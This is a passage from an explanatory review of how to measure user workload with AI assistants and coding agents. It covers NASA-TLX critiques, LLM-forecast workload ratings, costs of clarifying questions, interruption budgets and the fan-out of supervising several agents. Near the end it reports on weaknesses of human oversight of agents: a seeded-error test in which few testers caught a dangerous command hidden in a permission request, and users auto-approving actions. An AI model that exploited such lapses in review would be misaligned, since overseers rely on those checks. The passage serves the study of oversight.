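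There are two reasons to be less pessimistic. Each participant typed at only one speed, so they had no other speed to compare it with. It is also unclear how much harder the fast version was. People needed 11.81 steps per character on the fast version and 5.64 on the slow one, but each fast step took half as long. Going by those averages, a character took about 5.9 seconds on the fast version and 5.6 on the slow one. People who produce text at nearly the same rate may reasonably report similar workloads.

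The questionnaire did better on stability. People gave their typing round almost the same score after the hard memory task (50.6) as after the easy one (49.9). That is reassuring, but the questionnaire had missed a difference in difficulty, so it might also miss the influence of an earlier task. The instructions had also told people to rate only the typing.

The score predicted performance poorly. Its correlation with typing speed was −0.23, so faster typists reported slightly less workload. *What do subjective workload scales really measure?* (Matthews, De Winter and Hancock, 2019) also compares workload ratings with ten measures of performance on demanding tasks, such as watching for rare signals or driving in a simulator. Higher overall workload went with worse performance on only four of them, whereas the performance scale by itself matched actual results on seven.

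Their figures also suggest why the combined score was worse at predicting performance. In the three tasks that required sustained watching, people who reported more effort performed better, and people who thought they had done badly performed worse. Both answers raise the workload score, so their opposite relationships with performance partly cancel out in the total.

A better test of sensitivity is to have the same people do an easy and a hard version of a task. Kuo, Morris and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Synthetic TLX* with 162 people, who drafted emails, bought items on a mock website or solved a mystery by questioning a chatbot. Each person did a plain version of one task and two versions made harder in different ways, and the order varied between people. In all three tasks, both harder versions scored significantly higher than the plain one, by 3 to 13 points on Raw TLX. One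 of the harder chatbots restated each request, summarised the file it had just displayed and kept inviting the user to take the next step. These behaviours, which are common in real assistants, raised the average score from 46.1 to 52.4.

### Whether the six ratings can be added

Bolton, Biltekoff and Humphrey (2023), in *The Mathematical Meaninglessness of the NASA Task Load Index*, object to combining the ratings at all. Their argument depends on whether the ratings are ordinal or interval. On an *ordinal* scale, the numbers only give an order, like finishing places in a race. On an *interval* scale, equal gaps are equal amounts, as with degrees Celsius. In measurement theory, a comparison is *meaningful* only if it comes out the same under every renumbering that preserves the scale's information. Bolton and colleagues found that in most situations the TLX ratings count as interval when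 researchers analyse groups, but only as ordinal for a single person. They concluded that neither the weighted nor the raw combined score is meaningful, and they recommend analysing each TLX scale separately.

Adding ratings into a total can be misleading. Suppose one person gives an assistant 60 for mental demand and 30 for frustration, and gives another assistant 40 and 45. The totals are 90 and 85, so the second assistant looks easier. But if the frustration ratings only express an order, the 45 could just as well be 60, since both are above 30. The second assistant's total would then be 100, and it would look harder. Even if the gaps within each scale are equal, ten points of frustration may not represent the same amount of workload as ten points of mental demand. With the original ratings, if frustration counts double, the totals become 120 and 130, and the second assistant again looks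 harder.

The logic is sound, but how much it matters depends on the ratings. If a person rates one assistant lower than another on all six scales, its total will be lower however anyone stretches or weights the scales. The scales also tend to rise and fall together, which Hart takes as a sign that they all measure aspects of the same thing. But sometimes they move in opposite directions, for example when an assistant reduces the thinking a task requires but irritates its user. The total then depends on how much frustration counts as equal to a given amount of thinking, and Raw TLX treats a point of each as equal. This convention is defensible, like a university's averaging of marks in history and physics, but a different one could rank the assistants differently.

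How strictly to apply the rules about levels of measurement is unsettled, and Williams notes in *Levels of measurement and statistical analyses* that the rules confuse many researchers and students about whether to follow them rigidly. De Winter (2014), in *Controversy in human factors constructs and the explosive use of the NASA-TLX*, avoids the problem by taking an "operational" view, in which a workload score doesn't have to correspond to a real quantity as long as it predicts something useful. That standard is reasonable, but the combined score often fails it when performance is the outcome of interest, because the two are only weakly linked.

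Analysing the scales separately has a drawback too. With six comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, the probability of at least one false alarm would be about 26% if the scales were independent. Researchers also disagree about whether separate analysis is good practice. Babaei and colleagues criticise 20 papers in their sample for comparing individual scales without computing the total, but Bolton and colleagues recommend something close to this. The best compromise is probably for researchers to decide before the study whether they will analyse the total or the separate scales, which is an item on Babaei and colleagues' reporting checklist. They can still report all six averages so that readers can see whether they moved together.

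### Why researchers keep using it

The questionnaire is quick and needs only a form. Hart and Staveland's participants gave the six ratings in under a minute. Nearly 10% of the papers at CHI in 2024 used it. De Winter is unimpressed by this popularity and attributes it to a "Matthew effect", in which researchers choose the questionnaire because others already have. He found no sign that they were improving it. Such wide use would make results comparable across studies if everyone used the same version, but the CHI review suggests that they don't.

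The stronger argument for the questionnaire is that its ratings have been useful in practice. Matthews and colleagues doubt that workload is a single quantity, but they still credit workload scales with detecting dangerous levels of demand, comparing interfaces and predicting whether an operator can take on more. The questionnaire's separate scales can also help a designer find the source of a problem. Babaei and colleagues object that a high frustration rating doesn't show a designer what to fix, but it does give the designer a reason to ask users what annoyed them. The questionnaire remains a sensible choice for a study in which the same people use two versions of an assistant on similar tasks, but it is a poor basis for claims about how demanding an assistant is in absolute terms.

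### Comparing work with and without AI

Comparing workload with and without an AI assistant is harder than comparing it between two cockpit displays, because the assistant does part of the task. Hart and Staveland defined workload as the cost to a person of reaching a particular level of performance. If the assistant also changes the quality of the result, the two scores measure workload at different levels of performance.

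The performance scale can lower the workload score when an assistant improves the result, even if the work feels no easier. Suppose people who write a report by hand rate their performance at 60, and people who receive a polished draft from an assistant rate theirs at 15, where lower ratings mean better performance. If the other five ratings are the same, the second group's Raw TLX is 7.5 points lower. It is also unclear whose success the second group is rating, since the question is about how successful "you" were and the assistant wrote most of the text. Missed mistakes can also lower the score, because someone who accepts a plan without noticing an error will probably feel successful and report less workload than someone who catches the error and fixes it.

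A good or bad mood can shift the ratings too. The frustration scale runs from relaxed and content to discouraged and annoyed, so a friendly assistant could lower the score without removing any work. Researchers also can't easily separate feelings from effort. In the studies that David and colleagues pooled, which all used the NASA-TLX, ratings of effort and bad feelings rose together. Hart and Staveland warned that preconceptions can also bias ratings, and many participants will already believe that AI makes work easy.

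The order of the tasks affects the ratings because people judge a task against what they have just done. Hart lists this "context effect" among the questionnaire's problems. If everyone writes a report by hand and then writes one with an assistant, the second report may seem easier partly because the first was exhausting, or harder because people are now tired. Researchers usually vary the order to counter this, as Kuo and colleagues did. Hart also recommends giving people example tasks or instructions at the start, so that they have a shared idea of what counts as a low or high rating.

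Work with agents makes a single NASA-TLX rating harder to interpret. When a person waits most of an hour for an agent and then checks its code, peak workload is high, average workload is low, and total workload depends on how long the checking takes. One rating at the end mixes all three in unknown proportions, so a researcher who cares about the checking should ask for a separate rating of it. A rating at the end of the session also doesn't include the effort of later repairs, and neither does a timer that stops at that point.

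### Forecasting ratings with simulated people

People have to do a task before they can rate it on a questionnaire. Kuo and colleagues tested whether a language model could predict the ratings instead, by having Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rate the same emails, websites and chatbots as their 162 participants. They call this approach Synthetic TLX.

The instructions told the model either to estimate a person's workload as an AI or to imagine being the person, and either to read the task materials or to do the task. When it did the task, it wrote the email, clicked through the website from screenshots or questioned the chatbot. The forecasts matched people's ratings best when the model imagined being a person and did the task. With those instructions, its correlation with the human averages was highest in the chatbot task, at 0.834.

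That figure makes the forecasts look somewhat better than they are. It comes from 54 pairs of averages, which cover all six scales as well as the different versions of the task. Part of the agreement may come simply from knowing that computer work involves little physical demand. The forecasts were less reliable at predicting which of two versions is harder for people, which is what a designer needs to know. In the table, the published totals are divided by six to give Raw TLX scores, and the forecasts are those of the best-performing method.

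| Task | Rated by | Plain version | More complex version | Badly presented version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | People | 48.0 | 52.9 | 51.4 |
| Email | Model | 9.5 | 15.4 | 18.6 |
| Website | People | 20.3 | 26.4 | 33.5 |
| Website | Model | 19.8 | 30.8 | 25.1 |
| Chatbot | People | 46.1 | 57.5 | 52.4 |
| Chatbot | Model | 17.0 | 23.0 | 22.2 |

The model always rated both harder versions above the plain one, as people did. But under all four sets of instructions, it reversed people's order of the two harder versions for the email and website tasks. The email reversal means little, because people's ratings of those two versions did not differ significantly. The website reversal is more serious. In the badly presented shop, item names appeared only when the pointer was over a picture, and sizes required a separate guide. People found this shop clearly harder than the one with the more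 complex checkout, but the model rated the complex checkout harder. It overlooked the hidden item names in its explanations, which may partly explain the reversal.

The forecasts were also far too low for the two text-based tasks. Kuo and colleagues reduced this error by fitting a straight line from the model's scores to the human scores. But they fitted and evaluated the line on the same averages. Making such a correction for a new task also requires collecting ratings from people first.

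Kuo and colleagues propose using the forecasts for early drafts of a design and say they should not replace studies with people. They built a tool that uses the forecasts to compare successive versions of a website, and another that labels incoming emails by the workload of dealing with them. The forecasts seem good enough to warn a developer that a new feature has made a website harder to use, but not yet good enough to choose between two different designs. In the website task, a developer who relied on them would have picked the version that people found harder.

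## What do counts of questions and other interactions show?

Interaction counts are easy to collect because software can record them without asking the person to rate anything, and they show where in a session the person had to do something. However, a quick click and a difficult decision each count as one interaction, so a low total doesn't always mean little effort.

Interactions are usually counted in keystrokes, clicks, edits, turns or questions, and the choice of unit can change which assistant seems less demanding. Suppose one shopping assistant asks for a jacket's size, colour and maximum price in three separate messages, each with buttons to click. Another asks for all three in one message, and the shopper types "medium, navy, under $40". Both ask three questions, but the first takes three turns and three clicks, while the second takes one turn and about two dozen keystrokes.

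Fewer turns can also be a bad sign. Zheng and colleagues found that people who had answered clarifying questions sent fewer follow-up requests after seeing the assistant's answer. Counting later turns would make this look like saved effort, but these people also accepted more faulty answers, so they probably failed to make some necessary corrections. They accepted mistakes more often in parts of the decision that the questions had covered.

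### Edits in machine translation

Machine translation researchers faced the problem of measuring effort decades ago, because translators often correct a machine's draft instead of translating from scratch, which is called post-editing. In *How to deal with errors in machine translation*, O'Brien (2022) explains that Hans-Peter Krings set the standard for measuring this effort by dividing it into three kinds. Temporal effort is the time spent, technical effort is the typing, deleting and moving of text, and cognitive effort is the mental work of finding errors and deciding how to fix them. Krings thought that cognitive effort had the most influence on how long the job took.

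Technical effort is the easiest of the three to count. A simple measure, the Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of single-character changes that turn one text into another. Changing "He drinks" to "He is drinking" takes six. Translation researchers more often use the Translation Edit Rate (TER), which counts whole words:

TER = fewest word insertions, deletions, substitutions and moves / words in the corrected version

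If a translator replaces two words in a 20-word sentence, the edit rate is 0.10, whether the replacements were obvious or took ten minutes to find.

Koponen (2012), in *Comparing human perceptions of post-editing effort with post-editing operations*, looked for sentences whose apparent difficulty did not match the amount of editing. Three professional translators had judged how much editing each machine translation from English into Spanish would need. In 37 sentences, they thought at least half the text needed changing, but the actual edit rate was 0.33 or lower. These sentences averaged 40 words, compared with 19 in a set that had similar edit rates but looked easy to the translators. More of their words also had to be moved. Koponen suggests that long sentences make it hard to see what is wrong and plan the changes. However, the translators were estimating the amount of editing, so they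 may have misjudged some sentences.

An edit rate also leaves out work that the translator undoes. *Cognitive Demand and Cognitive Effort in Post-Editing* (Lacruz, Denkowski and Lavie, 2014) gives the example of a translator who starts to change a sentence, then restores the original. The edit rate is zero, although the translator has typed and thought. To detect the thinking, the researchers counted pauses of at least 0.3 seconds in the typing of five post-editors. Pauses per word correlated strongly with the edit rate (0.75), so counting edits worked fairly well on average, even though it missed such cases.

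Different counts can also suggest different savings from the same tool. In *Assessing Post-editing Effort in the English-Hindi Direction* (2021), translators correcting a machine's draft made 59% fewer keystrokes and stopped to think 63% fewer times than when translating from scratch, but their average pause was 12% longer.

Edit counts are a reasonable way to predict how much a translator will get done, though they are poor at showing whether a particular sentence was hard. *Estimating post-editing effort* (2019) found that edit-based measures, including TER, matched translators' measured productivity better than direct human ratings of translation quality did.

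### A cost for each question

In a conversation with an assistant, the nearest equivalent of an edit is a question the user has to answer. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that clarify vague requests, reports the average number of clarifying turns and an average "total cost". That cost currently reflects mainly the computing expense of the text the assistant processes and produces, and is only loosely related to the user's effort. The benchmark also records how often an assistant asks vague or ungrounded questions, which a count of turns would not distinguish from other questions.

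Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, tried to build the quality of a question into the count. They studied agents that handle customers' requests, and gave each conversation a *user-attention cost*:

*A* = Σ [1 + (1 − *r*/20) + (1 − *v*/10)]

The sum covers every message in which the agent makes an optional request, such as a clarifying question or a suggestion for the user to accept or decline. Each message counts as 1 to begin with. An LLM judge then scores how easy it is to read and answer (*r*, from 0 to 20) and how valuable the question is (*v*, from 0 to 10). A question is valuable if the task depends on the answer, the user can supply it, and the agent can't find it in the conversation or with its tools. The judge scores value without reading the user's reply, so a sensible question doesn't lose points if the answer turns out not to matter.

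Suppose a customer wants to exchange a shirt, and the agent asks which size they would like instead. If the judge gives this question *r* = 18 and *v* = 9, the formula gives the conversation a penalty of 1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.2. Another agent sends a rambling message asking the customer to confirm which order they mean, although the account contains only one. With *r* = 10 and *v* = 2, that conversation's penalty is 1 + 0.5 + 0.8 = 2.3. This is almost twice the first penalty, although a question count would treat the two conversations as equal.

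The equal weights are a convention that the researchers fixed before collecting any human judgements. A cost of 2.3 therefore doesn't mean the second conversation takes nearly twice as long or feels nearly twice as tiring. Steps that the company's policy requires, such as verifying the customer's identity, add nothing to the cost.

### Comparison with human judgement

To test the formula, two professional annotators read 120 pairs of conversations without knowing their costs and judged which conversation in each pair would be more tiring for the user. In 60 pairs, both conversations contained the same number of optional messages, so a question count could not have ranked them. Leaving out ties, the annotators picked the conversation with the higher cost 75% of the time (confidence interval 65% to 85%).

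In the other 60 pairs, the number of messages differed. Annotators said the conversation with more messages had the more burdensome questions 91% of the time, but they found it more tiring overall only 62.5% of the time. Something besides the number of questions makes a conversation tiring, and it doesn't seem to be the length of the questions. In the equal-count pairs, annotators chose the conversation with more words in its questions 57% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

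Almost all of the formula's success came from question value, which by itself matched the annotators' choice 74% of the time, compared with 57% for reading effort. But Zhang and colleagues had chosen pairs of conversations with clearly different total costs, and the two conversations in a pair usually differed much more in value than in readability. The study therefore had little chance of detecting an effect of badly written questions, and the selection may also have made the whole formula look more accurate than it is.

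The annotators also judged transcripts of conversations with simulated customers and did not answer the questions. A pointless question may irritate an annotator more than a user who can answer it with one word, or less than a user in a hurry. The 75% is reasonable evidence that people notice unnecessary questions, but weak evidence of how much those questions would tire real users.

### Limits on the number of questions

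An *interruption budget* is a fixed limit on how many optional questions an agent may ask in one task. Zhang and colleagues tested limits of one, two and three questions with eight models on retail, airline, telecom and online shopping tasks. GPT-5.5 played the customer, who began with a vague request and gave details only when asked. Once an agent reached its limit, the software blocked further optional questions and returned an instruction to use its best judgement. Without a limit, agents sent an average of 2.84 optional messages per task.

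The table gives averages across all eight models and four kinds of task. The task score, which the paper calls the reward, measures how well the agent did what the customer wanted.

| Optional questions allowed | Attention cost saved | Task score (0–100) | Share of score kept | Share of the gain from asking kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 35.4 | 72% | 0% |
| One | 73% | 42.3 | 86% | 49% |
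| Two | 52% | 45.4 | 92% | 71% |
| Three | 36% | 46.6 | 94% | 80% |
| No limit | 0% | 49.4 | 100% | 100% |

The limits therefore cut attention cost by 36% to 73% while keeping 86% to 94% of the score. But agents that asked no optional questions already earned 72% of the score, so the last column, which includes only the 14 points that asking adds, is a fairer measure of the loss from a limit. With a limit of one question, agents lose half of those points.

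The three-question limit lowers the score by 2.8 points and reduces cost by 1.58 units, or about 1.8 points lost per unit avoided. The limit is worth having only for users who mind being asked enough to give up more than 1.8 points to avoid one unit of cost.

The averages also combine very different results across tasks. In online shopping, agents limited to one question kept 93% of the gain from asking, compared with 20% to 35% in the other three areas. A shopping agent can ask for the size, colour and price in one message, which the limit counts as one question. Under a limit of one, 64% of agents' optional messages contained several questions, up from 53%. But this bundling accounted for little of the saving, which was 68% when counted by individual questions and 70% when counted by messages.

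The exempt steps matter more because agents sent more than three per task and the limits did not reduce them. If each one counts as one unit of effort, the savings from limits of one, two and three questions fall to 38%, 27% and 17%. These lower figures are closer to what the customer would notice, since looking up an order number takes the same effort whether the agent chose to ask for it or company policy required it.

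The extra weight the formula gives to reading effort and low value made little difference to these results. Counting messages alone gives reductions of 70%, 49% and 33%, only a few points below those from the full formula. Counting messages is enough for a developer who wants to know whether a limit reduces the number of interruptions. The formula is more useful for comparing agents that ask equally often.

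Question limits worked less well on research tasks, where the simulated user remembered up to 20 clues about something the agent had to find. Limits of one to eight questions reduced the cost by 16% on average and lowered the score from 32.7 to 29.6. Fewer questions are unnecessary when the person holds much of the information a task needs.

### Asking sparingly and asking well

Zhang and colleagues also tried a simpler approach, a prompt telling the agent that every question takes the user's time and attention and that it should ask only when it could not proceed otherwise. The prompt saved just 16% of the user's attention and lowered the score by 2.4 points. The three-question limit lowered the score by 2.8 points but saved more than twice as much attention. With the prompt, agents gained about as much from each unit of attention as before, so they had not become noticeably better at choosing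 what to ask.

Telling an agent about a limit on optional messages can raise its attention cost. In online shopping, agents with no limit averaged only 1.28 optional messages per task. When the prompt allowed them up to three, their attention cost rose by 10%. A limit can't cause extra questions by itself, so the researchers attribute the rise to the prompt, which apparently encouraged some models to use their allowance.

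A limit also doesn't help the agent decide which questions to ask, so the researchers added a review step. The same model checks each proposed question against a record of everything the user has said, then approves it, replaces it with a better one or blocks it. Under the same limits, the review reduced attention cost by a further 13% and lowered the score by 0.8 points. It removed 20% of the questions that the judge scored 4 or below for value, but only 5% of those scored 8 or above.

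When the model reviewed its questions without the record, it removed good and bad ones at similar rates. The record made an especially clear difference in GPT-6-Astra's telecom conversations, where the rate of repeated questions about the customer's phone line was 36% without it and 1% with it. Being asked for the same number twice annoys customers, but a plain question count doesn't distinguish repeated requests from first ones.

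The improvement in question value is less certain than the reduction in questions. In choosing the more valuable of two questions, the original judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, matched human annotators 90% of the time, while Grok-4.6, a model from another company, matched them only 77% of the time. On a sample of 1,989 questions, the review raised average value by 3.5 points out of 100 on the original judge's scores but by only 0.7 on Grok-4.6's, an increase that could easily be chance. The original judge is probably more reliable, but the researchers had developed the scoring instructions with it. The review also adds about eight seconds of computing per task, and the cost formula doesn't include the user's waiting time.

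### Questions the agent should have asked

A more serious weakness of question value is that it covers only the questions an agent asks. An agent that asks one excellent question and guesses the other requirements gets a high average. To detect this, Zhang and colleagues also measured *recall*, the share of the user's unstated requirements that came out during the conversation.

They could do this in the shopping tasks because they knew what each simulated shopper wanted. A shopper might say only "Find me milks & creams" while having a dietary requirement, a package size and a maximum price in mind. Shoppers had 7.1 such requirements on average, and agents with no limit on questions discovered 31% of them, or about two. In these tasks, failing to ask for needed information was a bigger problem than asking too much.

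The review step made this worse, reducing recall from 28% under the limits alone to 23%. Part of the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for the smaller number of questions. The reviewing model had treated the options on a product page as the shopper's preferences. For example, it might block a question about waist size because the page listed the available sizes, even though the list didn't show which one the shopper wore. Nearly 95% of the questions it blocked concerned something the shopper had not yet told the agent.

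The researchers then changed the rule to require the model to give a specific reason for blocking a question, such as an earlier answer from the shopper. With three models, recall rose from 28% to 33% and the task score from 40.0 to 45.2, while average question value fell slightly. An evaluation based only on question value would therefore have ranked the worse agent higher. In development tests on retail tasks, however, the new rule seemed to lower the score, so the researchers used it only for shopping.

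### Differences between models

Models varied widely in how much they gained from the attention they used. With no limit, GPT-6-Astra and Grok-4.6 gained 7.8 and 7.3 points per unit of attention over not asking, and none of the other six gained more than 3.3. On telecom tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 optional questions and gained 5.5 points, while GPT-6-Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. Grok-4.3 had the second-highest score when it couldn't ask questions, but ranked sixth in gain per unit of attention.

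So one limit on questions won't suit every model. If a unit of attention is worth three points, the three most efficient models did best with two or three questions and the other five with one, so a strict limit makes most sense for a model that asks badly.

These comparisons depend partly on the judge, which rated messages from OpenAI's models as slightly more readable than the annotators did. However, counting messages instead would not have changed the order of 237 out of 252 pairs of models. The exempt steps are a bigger complication here too. GPT-6-Astra sent about 12 exempt messages per telecom task, a category that includes prescribed troubleshooting on the customer's own device, so its 1.6 optional questions were a small part of what the customer had to deal with.

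### Simulated customers

All of the customers in these tests were simulated, and their instructions affected the results. The main tests used a reserved customer who never volunteered information. When Zhang and colleagues restored the benchmarks' original customer instructions, the attention cost of unlimited asking fell by 47% for GPT-6-Astra and by 24% for GPT-4.1.

Limits still saved attention with these customers, but the review step helped less consistently. When GPT-6-Astra was allowed one question, adding the review raised its score by 11.7 points with reserved customers and lowered it by 2.5 points with the others. The test used only 20 tasks in each of three areas, so these figures are imprecise. A developer whose users explain themselves fully at the start may get little from the review.

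Real customers also differ from both kinds of simulated customer in ways that could change the cost of a question. They can misunderstand it, answer wrongly or give up, and they may write longer replies, which the cost formula doesn't account for.

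## How is the load of deciding and supervising measured?

Decision load is the number and difficulty of the choices left to the user. Counting an assistant's questions measures how often it needs the user's input, but not how hard the user has to think about each question. Decision load has no standard scale, so researchers have to rely on what they can observe: how many choices reach the user, how many options each one has, how much the user must read to choose well, how serious a wrong choice would be, and how often the assistant interrupts other work.

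### Ten approvals and one hard choice

Suppose a developer is building a booking system with a coding agent. On Monday the agent asks ten times for permission to run tests. On Tuesday it asks once how to store customers' payment records, and attaches a memo comparing three designs.

| | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Choices | 10 | 1 |
| Options per choice | 2 | 3 |
| Words to read | 100 | 950 |
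| Cost of a wrong answer | A minute of computing | Weeks of rebuilding |
| Interruptions | 10 | 1 |

Monday's load is ten times Tuesday's if every decision counts equally, but Tuesday's is nearly ten times Monday's if load is measured by reading time. Combining interruptions, reading and risk into a single total would require weighting them against each other, and the right weights differ between people and between days. Someone in the middle of a difficult proof may prefer one long memo to ten pop-ups, while someone clearing an inbox may hardly notice the pop-ups. Zhang and colleagues' attention cost doesn't solve this problem, because a clear and valuable question adds about one unit however long the person has to think about the answer. Reporting the five quantities separately is safer.

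Real users also treat small and large decisions differently. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, a coding agent, reject 3% of its requests for permission to take a single action but 39% of the plans it presents.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers, most of them at one large technology company. They found that developers oversaw agents in four ways, by setting limits before writing a prompt, planning jointly with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result. The developers aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. A log of approvals would miss most of these choices, including the choice not to read the code.

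### Neglect time and fan-out

Robotics researchers took a different approach and asked how many machines one person can run. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, define *neglect time* (*NT*) as the expected time a person can ignore a robot before its performance drops below a chosen threshold. *Interaction time* (*IT*) is the expected time the person then needs to bring it back to peak performance. The number of identical, independent robots that one person can manage is the *fan-out*:

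fan-out = *NT* / *IT* + 1

While one robot runs unattended, the person has time to deal with *NT* / *IT* other robots, and the 1 stands for the robot that is running.

The same formula works for AI agents. If a coding agent can run for 12 minutes before it needs the developer, and checking and redirecting it takes 4 minutes, the fan-out is 12/4 + 1 = 4. *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich, 2003) also computes the share of the person's time that each robot takes. Here each agent takes 4/(4 + 12), or 25%, so four agents would take all of the developer's time. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Three agents would keep the developer busy 75% of the time, so two is more realistic.

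Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, measured fan-out directly by giving people 18 simulated robots to search a maze and counting how many were active at once. The average was 1.5 with robots that stopped at obstacles. It was 5.1 with robots that could plan a route around nearby obstacles, and rose to 9.1 when the maze had fewer obstacles. These participants were competing for prize money. Earlier participants, who had no prizes to win, often kept fewer robots going than they seemed able to handle. Fan-out therefore depends on how hard people are willing to work, and a high figure doesn't mean the work is comfortable.

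### Where the formula fails

A slower machine gets a better score than a faster one. If our coding agent took 24 minutes to do the same work, the fan-out would rise from four to seven. The developer would still finish one piece of work every four minutes, but would have to keep track of seven agents. Olsen and Goodrich warn about this problem with neglect time and recommend also measuring how well the task gets done.

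The formula also assumes that the person attends to each machine the moment it needs help. In practice, two machines may need help at once, or the person may not notice that one has stopped. Cummings and Mitchell add this waiting time (*WT*) to the formula:

fan-out = *NT* / (*IT* + *WT*) + 1

If each agent waits two minutes for the developer to finish with another agent, and two more before the developer notices it, the fan-out falls from 4 to 12/8 + 1 = 2.5. In a simulation where people supervised four unmanned aircraft, including waiting time reduced the predicted capacity by up to 67%, and the largest delays came from operators who hadn't noticed that an aircraft needed them. The reduction was still 36% when a highly automated system left only exceptions to the operator. Waiting is more dangerous for an aircraft than for a coding agent, which usually sits idle, so developers can tolerate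 longer waits.

Supervising several coding agents at once seems to be a heavy load. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, interviewed 14 developers who regularly ran several agents, most commonly three at a time. The developers sometimes found that an agent had been waiting for an answer to a question they had missed. The researchers then built a dashboard showing which agents need attention, and 16 developers tried it on short coding tasks. With the dashboard, they completed tasks at a 63% higher rate and reported less effort in keeping track, but they did not feel significantly more in control. It is easier to help developers notice that an agent has stopped than to help them judge whether its work is good.

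Interaction time isn't constant either. Olsen and Wood divide it into choosing which robot to attend to, recalling what that robot was doing, working out a solution and giving the command. Choosing and recalling take longer with more robots. One developer in the interviews could not remember what they had told an agent in another window. If running four agents lengthens each interaction from four minutes to six, the fan-out drops to three, and the fourth agent is no longer manageable.

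People may also intervene before they have to. Olsen and Wood found that users redirected robots they saw heading for a dead end and gave short instructions to robots they didn't trust, so tests of robots running alone overestimated neglect time. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates how long a robot can run by itself from how long the person thinks it can. Its model predicted fan-out better than the two most common older models, which both overestimated it. A more capable agent won't free much of a developer's time until the developer believes it is more capable.

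Averages are misleading when agents have uneven demands. Suppose three agents can run alone for 30, 12 and 6 minutes and need 8, 3 and 1 minutes of attention. The averages are 16 and 4 minutes, which gives a fan-out of five. For mixed teams, Crandall and colleagues check whether each robot can run alone for as long as the operator needs to attend to all the others. The agent that can run for only six minutes fails this check because the other two need 11 minutes between them, so the developer can't supervise even these three agents without letting one stand idle.

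All of these calculations treat the machines as independent, but coding agents often aren't. One developer whom Long and colleagues interviewed found that reconciling overlapping changes took longer than doing the tasks one after another would have.

### What an interruption costs

The time spent answering an agent is only part of the burden of an interruption, because the person also has to find their place again. Medical Xpress' *Now where was I again?* (2009) describes a Cardiff University experiment in which interrupting a seven-step computer task for just five seconds made people slower at the next step.

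Over a longer task, people can make up the lost time. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008) had 48 people play a human-resources manager and answer three batches of 12 emails. During two of the batches, a "supervisor" phoned or messaged them about every two minutes. Not counting the interruptions, people finished the interrupted batches in about 20.5 minutes and the uninterrupted one in 22.8, with no significant difference in errors. But their stress ratings rose from 6.9 to more than 9 on a 20-point scale, and they also reported more frustration, time pressure and effort. Timing the email work alone would miss this strain and make the interruptions look helpful. Questions about the emails and questions about unrelated topics had similar effects. Mark and colleagues think people worked faster to compensate for the time they expected to lose.

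However, *Single And Multiple Interruptions Increase Task Performance Time* (2010) reports the opposite pattern, with longer task times but no effect on stress. Interruptions probably lengthen tasks when people can't hurry and increase strain when they can, so a study of agents that interrupt should measure both time and strain.

The cost also depends on what the person is doing at the time. Horvitz and Apacible (2003), in *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption*, put a price on it by asking how much a user would pay to avoid a particular interruption:

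expected cost = Σ *p*(*A*) · *u*(*D*, *A*)

Here *p*(*A*) is the probability that the user is in state *A*, such as deep concentration or conversation, and *u*(*D*, *A*) is what the user would pay to avoid interruption *D* in that state. Suppose a developer would pay $4.00 to avoid an agent's question during deep concentration and $0.50 otherwise, and there is a 30% chance that the developer is concentrating deeply. The expected cost of asking is 0.3 × 4.00 + 0.7 × 0.50, or $1.55. If an immediate answer is worth less than that, the question should wait. However, these amounts are what people say they would pay, and they don't actually have to pay them.

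The system estimated the user's state from computer activity, the calendar, a camera and a microphone. Two people labelled video of five hours of their own office work by how costly an interruption would have been (low, medium or high). Models trained on these labels were right 73% of the time for one person and 64% for the other, compared with 53% and 37% for always guessing the most common label. These accuracies are probably too high, because the researchers divided the recordings into two-second pieces and tested on a random selection, so most test pieces were recorded within seconds of a training piece. When they applied each person's model to the other person, accuracy fell to 28% and 32%, which is worse than guessing the most common label. An assistant would have to learn each user's habits separately or start from a model trained on many people, which did better in their tests.

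### What a high approval rate means

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. That could mean nearly all the requests are fine, or that people click "approve" without reading. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 30 of them harmful, and two reviewers each approve 97%. A careful reviewer rejects exactly the 30 harmful requests, while a careless one who rejects 30 at random catches only about one of them.

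Researchers can distinguish these reviewers by using *seeded errors*, which are requests known to be bad, and counting how many each reviewer catches. Anthropic ran such a test with 1,053 paid testers, replacing the text of one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command that had no real effect if approved. Only 143 testers (13.6%) caught it. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so real users may be more careful. Anthropic also published the result while making an automated check the default in place of these requests, so it had a reason to emphasise the weakness of human review. Still, a catch rate this low is unlikely if the testers were reading attentively. A fuller test would also measure how many harmless requests people rejected, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every seeded error.

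Review time is easier to collect but less conclusive. A short time can rule out careful reading of long material. At an average reading speed of 238 words a minute, Tuesday's 950-word memo takes about four minutes, so a developer who approves the design after ten seconds can't have read it all. But two seconds may be enough for a familiar command, and a long time is weak evidence of careful reading, because a developer who takes ten minutes may have been doing something else. Reading everything may not be possible, since one study that Long and colleagues cite found that coding agents produce text at least six times as fast as an average adult reads.

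The number of interventions is as ambiguous as the approval rate. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of an Anthropic study, reports that interventions per session among Anthropic staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Claude Code may have needed less correction, or staff may have been paying less attention. According to jc-aiwiki's summary of the study, new users approved all actions automatically in 20% of sessions and experienced users in more than 40%, but the rate at which users interrupted the agent also rose with experience, from 5% to about 9%. Experienced users seem to replace step-by-step approval with watching and stepping in, which someone counting only approvals would mistake for a loss of oversight.

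### Decision fatigue and "AI brain fry"

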